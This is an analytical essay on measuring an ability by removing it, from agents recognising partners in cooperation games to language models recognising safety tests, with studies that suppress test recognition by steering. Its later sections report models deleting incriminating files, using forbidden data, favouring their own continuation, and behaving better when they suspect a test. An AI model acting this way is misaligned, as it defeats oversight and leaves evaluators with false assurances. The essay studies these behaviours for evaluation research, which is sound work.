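In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) used a version in which each player gains 0.2 points if both cooperate and loses 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 0.3 and the other loses 0.3. Defecting is 0.1 points better whatever the other player does, so a selfish player defects in a single meeting.

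Now suppose that the two meet again and again, and that one of them starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. If each round counts for 99% as much as the one before, the other player's total is:

- always cooperating: 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20
- always defecting: 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = −19.5

If each round counted for only 20% as much as the one before, both totals would be 0.25 and the threat of retaliation would stop working. It would also stop working if the copying player couldn't tell who had defected against it.

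Recognition also lets an agent leave a bad partner. Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, give formulas for how much this can be worth. In their example, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 points when its partner cooperates and nothing when its partner defects, and half of the possible partners are cooperators. The formulas give these expected totals:

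| What the agent does | 2 meetings | 8 meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with its partner, whatever happens | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Leaves a partner that defects and tries another | 3.75 | 21.0 |
| Watches everyone in the first meeting, then picks known cooperators | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Knows the cooperators from the start (an oracle agent) | 6.0 | 24.0 |

Leaving defectors adds 9 points over eight meetings, three quarters of what perfect knowledge could add. Over two meetings it adds 0.75 points, one quarter of what perfect knowledge could add. A test with short episodes can therefore make recognition look unimportant.

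Agents don't always learn to use information that identifies other agents. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained agents on a game in which six players pair up to row boats across a river. Each player was purple or teal and also wore a small badge that identified it for the whole episode. When colour was correlated with good or bad rowing in training, the agents chose partners largely by colour, though agents with a memory did so less. Hiding the badges from such agents would probably reduce their reward only slightly, even though they could have got more reward by using the badges.

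### One blind agent or a blind group

Write S(a | b) for the average score of an agent of type a when all the others are of type b. There are then two gaps:

- individual gap = S(full | full) − S(blind | full)
- group gap = S(full | full) − S(blind | blind)

Only the group gap includes the change in everyone else's behaviour, and the two gaps can even have opposite signs.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) shows what changes when agents cannot recognise one another, using a game called Clean Up. Five players share a grid with an orchard and a river, and a player earns a point for each apple it picks. Pollution builds up in the river and slows apple growth, and above a certain level no apples grow. Any player can clean the river, but only by leaving the orchard, and everyone shares the benefit.

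When people played the game, McKee and colleagues classed each player in each round as a cleaner or a free rider. A cleaner in a group where everyone cleaned picked 372 apples on average. A free rider among four cleaners picked 466, and a free rider among free riders picked 110.

Suppose that players who can't recognise one another stop cleaning. If one player loses the ability and the others carry on, its individual gap is 372 − 466 = −94 apples, so recognition seems to be a handicap. If all five lose it, the group gap is 372 − 110 = 262 apples for each player. (The three averages come from rounds that happened to have different numbers of cleaners, and nobody made a single player blind.)

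Making players anonymous usually stops each one from recognising the others. It also weakens each player's incentive to protect its reputation, because the others cannot recognise it either. Changing the colours in only one player's view would isolate the effect of not recognising others.

### An orchard with and without identities

McKee and colleagues compared groups of agents under two conditions, identifiable and anonymous, using reinforcement learning to train a separate population of 120 agents for each. In the identifiable condition, every agent received a running record of how much each member of its group had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the record left out anything another player did more than nine squares away. After training, the researchers divided each population into 24 groups of five and tested each group in seven episodes.

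They also recruited 120 people, again in groups of five. Each group played seven rounds in each condition, and half the groups started with the anonymous condition. In the identifiable rounds, players had different colours, and bars on the screen showed everyone's recent cleaning. In the anonymous rounds, all other players were lavender, and each person saw only their own bar.

| Groups | Points, identifiable | Points, anonymous | Cleaning steps, identifiable | Cleaning steps, anonymous |
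|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 604 | 339 | 422 | 299 |
| People | 1,227 | 982 | 396 | 337 |

The agents' group gap of 265 points is a retrained gap, because each population learned under its own condition. The human gap of 245 points compares the same people with and without identities, so it is closer to a disabled gap, although they had seven rounds to adapt. Human and agent scores aren't directly comparable, because human rounds lasted 2,000 steps instead of 1,000 and apples grew back faster in them.

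The difference between the two conditions is far too large to be chance variation between episodes. But each condition had only one population, whose members learned by playing with one another, so the 24 groups are not independent training runs. A second pair of populations might give a noticeably different gap.

### The motive behind the agents' result

This result depends on something that McKee and colleagues built into the agents. Ordinary selfish agents generally don't learn to cooperate in Clean Up, so hiding their identities would make little difference. The researchers therefore added a reputation term to the reward for apples:

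r = −α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average, as far as the agent can observe it. Each cleaning step adds 1 to a player's record, which then fades by 3% per step, halving in about 23 steps. On average, α was 2.71 and β was 0.18. With these values, an agent one unit below the group's average loses 2.71 points per step, more than two apples' worth, while an agent one unit above it loses only 0.18. The term therefore mainly penalises cleaning less than the others, and slightly discourages cleaning more and being exploited.

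In the anonymous condition, an agent deep in the orchard may be too far from the river for the others' cleaning to enter its record. Its observed average then stays low, so it can pick apples with little or no penalty. The restriction therefore removed information and also weakened the incentive to clean. A control could separate these effects by calculating every agent's reward from the complete record while hiding that record from the agents in the anonymous condition.

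The formula also doesn't depend on which of the other players did the cleaning, since swapping the names of two of them would leave c̄ unchanged. The agents needed to know how much the others had contributed, but they could have responded to the reputation term without knowing which player was which.

### How similar were the people?

Anonymity lowered cleaning and earnings for people too, but by a smaller proportion. Anonymous human groups earned 80% as many points as identifiable ones, compared with 56% for the agents.

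People may also have had a different reason to clean than the agents did. They reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.0 on a seven-point scale) than when they were anonymous (1.8). The agents' reward depends on what they observe about others, not on whether anyone observes them.

McKee and colleagues argue that the two also cooperated in the same way, by taking turns at the river. Their turn-taking score is 0 if one player makes every visit and 1 if all five rotate perfectly. Agents scored 0.75 with identities and 0.56 without, and people scored 0.62 and 0.58. A chance baseline is useful here. If each of the five players were equally likely to make any given visit, the expected score would be

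1 − 0.2 × (1 + 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.8² × 0.5 + 0.8³ × 0.25) ≈ 0.59

A player who returns after zero, one, two or three visits by others receives a penalty of 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, respectively. By this measure, the identifiable agents clearly took turns, while the identifiable people were only slightly more orderly than a random sequence.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same number of participants and identical test statistics, so it appears to be a further analysis of the same experiment rather than a replication. Anonymous groups still cleaned 85% as much as identifiable ones, so the paper's claim that anonymity destroys human cooperation in this game is too strong.

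Researchers have also got agents to cooperate in Clean Up through motives other than reputation, for instance by making them dislike unequal rewards or copy how much others clean. Hughes and colleagues argue that anonymity wouldn't affect these agents, because their motives don't depend on knowing who is who. This is plausible for agents that dislike inequality, but less convincing for those that copy cleaning, because the anonymous condition also hid much of the cleaning they would copy. Hughes and colleagues didn't train either kind of agent without identities, so their claim remains a prediction. They also accept that something other than reputation could explain the human results.

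### When knowing names makes cooperation harder

Son and colleagues found that letting agents identify their opponents can reduce cooperation. They trained groups of 32 agents to choose partners and then play the prisoner's dilemma with them. Every agent saw its opponent's last 1, 5 or 10 actions, and in half of the six settings it also saw the opponent's number, written as five binary digits. They trained agents from scratch 20 times in each setting, for 200,000 rounds.

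Without the numbers, the length of the history did not significantly affect how much the agents cooperated by the end of training. With the numbers and a history of one action, mutual cooperation rose to about 40% of interactions early in training, then fell below 30%, significantly lower than in any other setting. With the numbers and a history of 5 or 10 actions, it was above 50%, not significantly different from the groups without numbers. So the group gap for identity was negative with the shortest history and too small to detect with longer ones.

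Son and colleagues attribute this to cooperators having more to learn than defectors. Few agents choose to play with a defector, so a defector mostly meets partners it picks itself and only needs to learn to exploit them. Many different agents choose to play with a cooperator, and it must learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately, which takes longer.

Counting the possible situations makes the burden clearer. An agent that sees only its opponent's last action faces two situations, and it has four possible strategies:

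- always cooperate;
- always defect;
- copy the opponent's last action;
- do the opposite of it.

With 31 numbered opponents, there are 62 situations and 2⁶² possible strategies, and a lesson about one opponent may not apply to any other. A history of ten actions creates even more situations (1,024), but a lesson about one habitual defector applies to any agent with a similar record. This fits the researchers' suggestion that agents with longer histories relied less on identity. Partner choices were also more concentrated on a few agents when identities were available, and less concentrated when histories were longer.

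These patterns support the explanation but don't test it directly. If cooperators only needed more time to learn, cooperation might have recovered later in training, but it was still slowly falling. The binary code may also have made the task harder. The codes for 13 and 15, 01101 and 01111, differ in only one digit, so a network could easily confuse a friendly agent with a hostile one. Giving each opponent its own input would show whether the code was part of the problem.

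The result also doesn't show that any single agent would be better off without the numbers, because either all 32 agents had them or none did. One agent that could recognise exploiters in a group that couldn't might do very well.

### Knowing an opponent's program

Recognising an opponent is useful only if the agent knows something about how it plays. Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, measured the value of that knowledge in four programming games, including one about snakes and one about robot tanks. A language model, the challenger, wrote a program to beat a fixed opponent. The two programs played 30 games, the challenger saw the results and revised its program, and this continued for five rounds. The challenger played under three conditions:

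- **Blind:** it received only the rules of the game.
- **Recovered:** it also received a reconstruction of the opponent's program, which a language model had written after studying the opponent's behaviour.
- **Oracle:** it received the opponent's actual program.

The measure was

gain = win rate with information − blind win rate

The same model played under all three conditions without retraining, although a blind challenger could still adapt by rewriting its program. The opponents never changed, so the experiment removed knowledge from only one agent.

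All five challengers won most often with the actual program, less often with the reconstruction, and least often when blind. GPT-5 and a smaller model in the same family gained a lot from the actual program in the first round, but the gain shrank towards zero as their blind versions learned from the results. The gain persisted for DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast, whose blind versions hardly improved. Measuring only the first round would have overstated how much the stronger models needed the program, while the last round alone would not have shown that it helped them early on.

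Rahmani and colleagues also conclude that weaker players benefit more from information, because each model gained more against opponents it had rarely beaten when blind. The correlations between blind win rate and gain ranged from −0.41 to −0.81 for the actual program. But the gain is calculated by subtracting the blind win rate, so a lucky blind run raises one and lowers the other. This makes the correlation negative even if information helps equally against every opponent. If the win rates with and without information varied by the same amount and were unrelated, the expected correlation would be −1/√2, or about −0.71. The changes over the five rounds are better evidence, though they come from only five models.

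The reconstructions were probably better than usual, because the researchers chose the five opponents in each game whose programs they had recovered most accurately. But they also advised challengers in the prompt to write robust programs instead of fragile exploits, which may have reduced the benefit of knowing the exact code. The number of runs is unclear, because the paper reports 540 in one place and 720 in another, while five models, three conditions, 20 opponents and three repetitions would make 900.

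To reconstruct an opponent, a model watched it play 20 others in each of five rounds. The model could also write up to five test opponents per round to provoke informative behaviour. Rahmani and colleagues scored each reconstruction by how far its actions differed from the real opponent's in the same situations. Across twelve models and a larger set of opponents, the reconstructions closed between 34% and 72% of the distance between a simple starter program and the real opponent. Models often did almost as well by watching alone. GPT-5 ended at an average distance of 0.15 with test opponents and 0.16 without them, although DeepSeek v4 Pro's distance fell from 0.26 to 0.20 when it could use them.

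### Recognising a partner by its behaviour

Much simpler agents can also learn about a partner by playing with it. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a cooking game in which two players prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agents' networks had a memory but no component designed to model a partner, and their only reward came from the cooking.

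Partners differed in how fast they could do each of the two jobs. One might wait two steps between actions when preparing ingredients and ten when serving. The agent could tell its partner which job to do, but it never received these waiting times. The best choice depended on the partner, so it was useful for the agent to work out its partner's strengths.

In tests with new partners in five kitchens, this agent scored higher than a version without memory and a version that had trained with only one partner. It was also better at giving each partner the job they did faster. The version without memory serves as a retrained blind agent because it can't build up an impression of its partner. But it also can't remember anything else that happened in the kitchen, so its lower score doesn't measure partner recognition alone.

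The researchers then tested whether simple classifiers could read a partner's speed from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, the classifiers did no better than ones trained on random data, as expected, since the agent had seen nothing yet. Accuracy rose as the two worked together, though much less for an agent that had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't assign jobs. Agents apparently learned to track their partners' abilities mainly when they could act on that information.

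This makes it hard to remove recognition by hiding names. An agent that knows its partner is slow at serving may not need to know who the partner is, and in the prisoner's dilemma a longer record of actions gave agents something to rely on besides the opponent's number. If a group does as well after researchers make everyone look the same, its members may still be telling one another apart by how they act. Researchers could help check this by training a classifier to identify each partner from the agent's memory. If the classifier succeeds, the agent isn't fully blind to its partners' identities.

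## How much does a model's good behaviour depend on recognising a test?

A language model can recognise that it is being tested without being told, just as an agent can recognise a partner without seeing a name. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It complicates safety testing, because a model that behaves well after recognising a test may behave differently with real users.

The UK AI Security Institute simulated work at an AI company and gave models chances to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting and in 26.5% when it didn't. The study found no sabotage by any of the four models, but a model that suspects a test has an obvious reason to behave well.

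The blind baseline here is the same model with its recognition of tests suppressed. If the baseline behaves worse than the full model, some of the full model's good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test.

### Suppressing recognition inside the network

Since the text that reveals the test also sets the task, developers weaken the recognition inside the network:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they describe a test. One might state that the assistant is undergoing testing, and the other that it is talking to a user.
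2. Run the model on both and record its activations. The average difference, v, is a direction that separates test-like contexts from ordinary ones.
3. Give the model a safety test, and subtract a multiple of v from its activations h as it runs: h′ = h − αv.
4. Compare its behaviour with that of the unaltered model.

This technique is called steering. A positive α suppresses recognition, and a negative α strengthens it. The steered model is a disabled agent because its weights stay the same. A retrained blind agent would have to learn from text that never discusses how people test AI models, which is impractical for a large model.

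Steering shifts the activations without erasing anything. Suppose activations average 6 along the direction in tests and 2 in ordinary conversations. Subtracting 4 lowers the test average to 2, so the rest of the network receives a typical value for an ordinary conversation. Subtracting 8 lowers it to −2, below the average for ordinary conversations. The subtraction also applies when the model hasn't recognised a test, and then it moves an ordinary value of 2 to one that may never have occurred in training.

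A strong enough push in any direction can impair a model. Refusing to delete evidence may take more reasoning than deleting it, so an impaired model might misbehave more often even if it still recognises the test. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with equally strong pushes in random or unrelated directions. Only the change beyond what these controls produce counts as evidence about recognition.

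Subtracting a random direction as a control can't rule out that the test direction, v, also encodes something else. If v encodes both test recognition and ethical caution, subtracting it weakens both, and the random-direction control would not detect the problem.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety that accompanied its release. Anthropic suppressed fourteen directions, one at a time. Four came from pairs of prompts, and the other ten were features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into components that people can try to label. The features' labels included "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream".

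The main test used 100 honeypots, scenarios that offer the model a chance to misbehave, apparently without being caught. In one, the model works for a company, and emails reveal that a scan is about to uncover its own misconduct. A maintenance window would let it delete the incriminating files without leaving a log. Anthropic also used two other sets of scenarios, and gives figures for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on two of the three sets:

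| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves, recognition suppressed | Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some changed its behaviour. Most produced misbehaviour in 5% of scenarios or fewer, and the highest rate was 8–9%. If the score is the share of scenarios without misbehaviour, the largest disabled gap is 8–9 points. Suppressing ten random features reduced the mentions less and produced no misbehaviour.

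The highest of fourteen results is likely to overstate the effect of the direction that produced it. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the ten controls produced no misbehaviour on the same prompts. The controls are less convincing for the four directions that came from prompt pairs, because those directions varied in size, whereas Anthropic gave the random features the same size as the other features.

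The evidence from research sabotage is weak. With 50 scenarios, a rate of "a few percent" means one or a few cases. Zero cases in 50 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%, so the suppressed and unaltered models may not differ.

One honeypot response shows how hard individual cases are to interpret. The unaltered model refused to delete the incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When steering suppressed one direction, the model did its routine work and then deleted them. Anthropic treats this as a hint that the unaltered model refused partly because it recognised the test without saying so. But the steered model didn't discuss whether it should delete the files, as the unsteered model usually does when it misbehaves. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have weakened its reasoning.

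Longer tests gave similar results. In these, another AI model followed one of 50 instructions, playing the user and supplying the results of the tested model's actions. Suppressing either of two directions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features. In one scenario, the model had to build a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data alone, but with "Fake or suspicious content" suppressed, it used the data for training while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Most of the increase came from the model going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

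### Recognition and improvement during training

Sonnet 4.5 might have become better behaved during training only because it got better at recognising tests. Anthropic examined this by suppressing recognition, through steering, in an earlier version of the model that mentioned tests less often and already misbehaved occasionally. This increased misbehaviour more than it did in the final version, in some cases beyond Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. If only recognition had improved, suppressing it should have made the final version behave like the earlier one. It didn't, so Anthropic concludes that some of the improvement was independent of recognition. That conclusion assumes that suppression worked equally well on both versions, but recognition had grown stronger during training, so the same steering may have left more of it in the final version.

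A separate analysis used no steering, so it had the advantage of leaving the network undisturbed. Anthropic collected ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots from the earlier version and measured how active four of the features were. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance, but they explained little of the variation in behaviour.

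A model that behaves better when it recognises a test isn't necessarily deceiving its testers deliberately. As Anthropic points out, recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. If nothing reminds it of them in use, the tests would still overstate how well it behaves, just as they would if it were deceiving its testers.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic improved the controls for the next models. In the experiments in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the control directions came from pairs of sentences, as the test directions did, but the sentences had neutral content, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. This shared method makes the controls closer to the test directions than random features are. Anthropic set the strength to a tenth of the typical size of the model's activations, roughly the most it could use without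 making the model produce strange outputs.

Of four test directions, only the one that contrasted testing with conversation had a clear effect in the simulated conversations. It lowered the number of times the model mentioned a test and moderately increased misbehaviour. The steered Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.5 but less than the unaltered Sonnet 4.5. The effects differed greatly between behaviours:

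| Behaviour | Effect of suppressing the testing–conversation direction |
|---|---|
| Helping a user with misuse | clear increase |
| Following harmful instructions from the system's operator | clear increase |
| Self-preservation and seeking power | smaller increase |
| Deceiving users without being asked to | smaller increase |
| Research sabotage, blackmail, framing someone for crimes | stayed near zero |
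| Misleading a user on the operator's instructions | stayed near zero |
| Flattery and excessive agreement | stayed near zero |
| Answering biology questions | no significant change |

The biology questions tested for sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly to hide a dangerous ability. A model that sandbags in tests should score higher once it no longer recognises them. Scores did not change significantly when Anthropic suppressed this recognition, or when it also suppressed directions linked to refusal in case the model was withholding answers that looked dangerous. The questions covered laboratory protocols and cloning, so the result may not carry over to the more sensitive tests the company uses to decide how to protect a model.

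Anthropic repeated the suppression test on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it released only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model also reports two related investigations. One measures unspoken recognition of a test, and the other looks for unspoken awareness of an automatic grader during training.

### When suppressing and strengthening have the same effect

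Researchers outside the companies can steer only models whose weights are public. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) did this with a test of whether models favour their own survival. A model is given the same scenario twice, once as the system a company currently uses and once as the proposed replacement. Both versions contain the same benchmark scores, and the replacement always does better on average. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the current system when it has that role, and switching when it is the replacement.

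If models hide self-preservation when they recognise a test, suppressing recognition should raise this rate, and strengthening it should lower it. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Unaltered | Recognition suppressed | Recognition strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7 | 56.2 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 33.2 | 22.4 | 27.0 |

Both directions lowered Qwen's rate. Recognition can't easily explain this, because more of it and less of it should push behaviour opposite ways. What the two conditions share is that somebody disturbed the network. The changes can be split into a part that is the same in both conditions and a part that reverses with the direction:

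- shared part = (change when suppressed + change when strengthened) / 2 = (−10.8 − 6.2) / 2 = −8.5
- reversing part = (change when strengthened − change when suppressed) / 2 = (−6.2 + 10.8) / 2 = +2.3

So most of Qwen's change is common to both conditions. The part that reverses between them is small and has the wrong sign, since it would mean that stronger recognition slightly increases self-preservation.

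Steering could easily lower the self-preservation rate as a side effect of making the model's answers more random. A model that answered at random would choose the old system half the time in one role and the new system half the time in the other, giving a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Any disturbance that makes answers more random will therefore pull a higher rate down towards 25%, and Qwen's two steered results lie on either side of that figure. In another experiment by Migliarini and colleagues, storing a smaller Llama model's weights at very low precision cut its rate from 66.2% to 42.2%, probably without making the model better at recognising tests.

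Noise is an even simpler explanation. Qwen's unaltered rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 14.9 points, which is larger than either change. The steering results also include no control using an unrelated direction, which would have shown how much steering in an arbitrary direction changes the rate.

The Nemotron result looks more like an effect of recognition. Its rate was stable between runs, and strengthening recognition lowered it by 16.8 points, while suppressing recognition barely changed it. The same calculation gives a shared part of −8.65 and a reversing part of −8.15. The difference between strengthening and suppression might come from a side effect, but we'd also expect it if the model rarely recognised the test to begin with. It mentioned a test in only 0.8% of its outputs, compared with 5.2% after strengthening, so there may have been little recognition to suppress.

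Telling the model that it is being tested avoids directly altering its activations. When the instructions included the sentence "This is an evaluation", Qwen's self-preservation rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7%. The rate for a related Qwen model that answers without extended reasoning barely changed, from 76.6% to 78.7%. The first result fits the idea that recognition reduces self-preservation, but the 13.5-point drop is again smaller than the variation between runs.

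Migliarini and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that recognition systematically distorts their measurements. This is fair for these two models, but we can infer little from it about models that recognise tests more often, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which the team couldn't steer. That model mentioned a test in 9.4% of outputs and had a self-preservation rate of 12.7%.

### Does suppression remove recognition, or only its mention?

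A model that rarely mentions tests can still recognise them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example that the UK AI Security Institute found in two unaltered models. Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned a test in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when researchers asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

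Anthropic tried to measure how much test recognition remained in Opus 4.6 after steering to suppress it. It used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations. Anthropic applied the oracle at 50 randomly chosen points in each response to a blackmail scenario, and counted a response as showing unspoken recognition if the oracle's description suggested it at any point. Steering nearly eliminated spoken mentions of being tested. It also substantially reduced unspoken recognition, but the rate was still fairly high.

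The baseline was only partly blind, which limits what the near-zero blackmail rate can establish. The steered model didn't blackmail anyone, but according to the oracle, it often still recognised the test.

The oracle's rates may be too high, because a response is flagged if the oracle reports recognition at any of fifty points. If it wrongly reported recognition at 2% of points, independently, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% of responses in which there was none. The drop after steering is better evidence than the level that remained, provided steering doesn't change the oracle's error rate.

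In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared six open-weight models' internal recognition of tests with their written mentions of them. They built a test direction from 16 pairs of prompts and measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along it. At each model's best layer, the direction separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Benchmark questions also differ from users' messages in style, so the direction may partly reflect style. A language model then rated the responses from 0 to 3 for awareness of a test.

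At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0 for mentioning tests. A prompt's position along the direction barely predicted its score. The rank correlation was below 0.19 at every layer, about the same as for random directions. Steering towards the test side made models mention tests more, raising the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Steering the other way didn't consistently lower the score, because it was already close to zero. When a model hardly ever mentions tests, counting mentions is therefore a poor way to check whether suppression has worked.

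One of the six models was a Nemotron of the same size and family as the one in the self-preservation study. Only 0.17% of its responses showed any sign of awareness. When Heidari and colleagues read the direction at the end of the prompt, it did no better than chance after the earliest layers, though averaging over the whole prompt worked better in the middle layers. Both teams adapted their method from the same earlier work. Suppression may therefore have left Nemotron's self-preservation rate unchanged because the direction captured little of the model's recognition of the test.

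### A model that marks its own recognition

To check suppression properly, researchers would need to know when a model has recognised a test but doesn't mention it. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believes it is being tested. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents describing AI models that do this, then trained it further not to discuss tests or the sign in its reasoning.

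They steered this model towards ordinary use and, in a separate experiment, told it that it was not in an evaluation. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign on some of their datasets:

| Dataset | Unsteered | Steered towards ordinary use | Told it is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 99.9 | 79.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 90.6 | 0.1 |
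| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| SG-Bench (attempts to bypass safety rules) | 19.8 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 14.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Steering nearly eliminated the sign of recognition on tests where it was already uncommon, such as HarmBench, but left it on most answers to exam and factual questions. One sentence in the instructions was much more effective. Suppression can therefore reduce recognition itself, not just mentions of it, but the effect varies so much between kinds of test that results from HarmBench alone would have suggested steering worked almost perfectly.

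The model's sign is more informative for exams than for the scenarios in the system cards. It tended to appear on prompts where the original Qwen model commented on a test-like question, but not where the original suspected the motive behind a request. In simulated office scenarios of the kind used to test for blackmail, the sign appeared in 0.2% of answers, and in only 0.4% when the instructions announced an evaluation, so we can infer almost nothing about recognition from its absence there.

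Donnelly and colleagues also tested whether three methods of reading activations could predict the sign before it appeared. On four datasets, the best version of each method had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72, where guessing scores 0.5. Activation oracles scored lowest. This is a reason to be cautious about the oracle results for Opus 4.6, although Anthropic used its oracle on a different model and to look for a different kind of recognition.

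### Does the gap predict behaviour in use?

The case for treating the gap as a forecast of realistic use is that suppressing test recognition comes closer to the right comparison than any other available method. The model and scenarios stay the same, and the behaviour changes after an intervention, so the evidence is more than a correlation. In the better-controlled experiments, intervening on unrelated directions had smaller effects. Anthropic accepts that the Opus 4.6 result suggests, to some extent, that the model may help with misuse more often in realistic use than its tests indicate.

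The size of that increase is much less certain. Incomplete suppression makes the gap too small, because the steered model still behaves well in some scenarios that it recognises. Suppressing too much can make the gap too large. Suppressing "Fake or suspicious content", for example, may also make the model worse at noticing fraud, an ability it would normally still have with real users.

A model may also mistake real use for a test. Souly and colleagues distinguish recognition that comes from the environment, such as a tool that returns obviously fake results, from recognition that comes from the task itself. When they ran ordinary coding tasks in their simulated environment, the models could barely tell the transcripts from real use, and the best model was right 62% of the time. But every model they compared judged the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use. A request to help weaken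 another AI model's safeguards is unusual anywhere, so a model that takes it for a test in the laboratory may do the same in real use.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model faces the same kind of temptation in real use and mistakes it for a test with probability q. Its rate of misbehaviour would be

q × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it doesn't)

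Suppose a model misbehaves in 0% of honeypots normally and in 8% when its recognition of tests is suppressed, a difference close to the largest effect on Sonnet 4.5's honeypots. If the model never suspects a test in use, it would misbehave in 8% of similar situations. That rate falls to 4% if it suspects a test half the time, and to 0.8% if it suspects one nine times in ten. The suppressed model's rate is therefore the forecast only if the model never suspects a test in use, and only for situations as tempting as the honeypots, which are probably a tiny share of what users ask for.

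The same issue affects the clearest result for Opus 4.6, its greater willingness to help with misuse. Anthropic suggests that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the same check would lead it to refuse a real criminal's request, and results from the suppressed model would make its behaviour in real use look worse than it is. Researchers could examine this by measuring the testing–conversation direction on harmful requests from real users. If it were as active there as in the tests, suppressing it would remove something that is also present in real use.

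## When does the gap mislead because abilities interact?

The gap from removing one ability depends on which abilities the agent still has. If another ability can substitute for it, removing either one alone may produce a gap close to zero. If the two abilities help only when used together, removing either one may produce a gap equal to the benefit of having both.

Suppose the delivery robot has a camera and a memory of what it has done and seen. Researchers test four versions of it in two buildings, with these invented success rates in percent:

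| Building | Neither | Sight only | Memory only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 60 | 55 | 65 |
| Second | 5 | 5 | 5 | 65 |

In the first building, the robot can find reception by following the signs or by remembering the way. Removing sight lowers its score by 10 points and removing memory lowers it by 5, so a researcher who ran only those two baselines might conclude that the robot hardly needs either. But removing both lowers the score by 60 points, because each ability can largely replace the other, which is called redundancy.

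In the second building, a screen at the loading dock shows each parcel's room number, which the robot has to remember after it drives away. Without sight it can't read the number, and without memory it forgets it. Removing sight, memory or both lowers the robot's score by the same 60 points. Because of this synergy between the two abilities, their separate drops add up to 120 points, twice the drop from removing both.

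### Measuring the interaction

The four scores give a measure of how far the abilities depart from simply adding up:

interaction = S(both) − S(sight only) − S(memory only) + S(neither)

The interaction term is 65 − 60 − 55 + 5 = −45 in the first building, where the negative sign indicates redundancy, and 65 − 5 − 5 + 5 = +60 in the second, where the positive sign indicates synergy.

The interaction is −45 points partly because no success rate can exceed 100%. For the interaction to be zero, the robot with both abilities would have to score 60 + 55 − 5 = 110%. A fairer comparison assumes that each ability prevents a fixed share of failures, whatever else the robot has. Sight alone cuts failures from 95% to 40%, and memory alone cuts them to 45%. Under this assumption, both together would cut failures to 0.95 × (0.40 / 0.95) × (0.45 / 0.95) = 19%, for a success rate of 81%. The robot scores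 65%, so the abilities are still redundant, but the shortfall is 16 points instead of 45.

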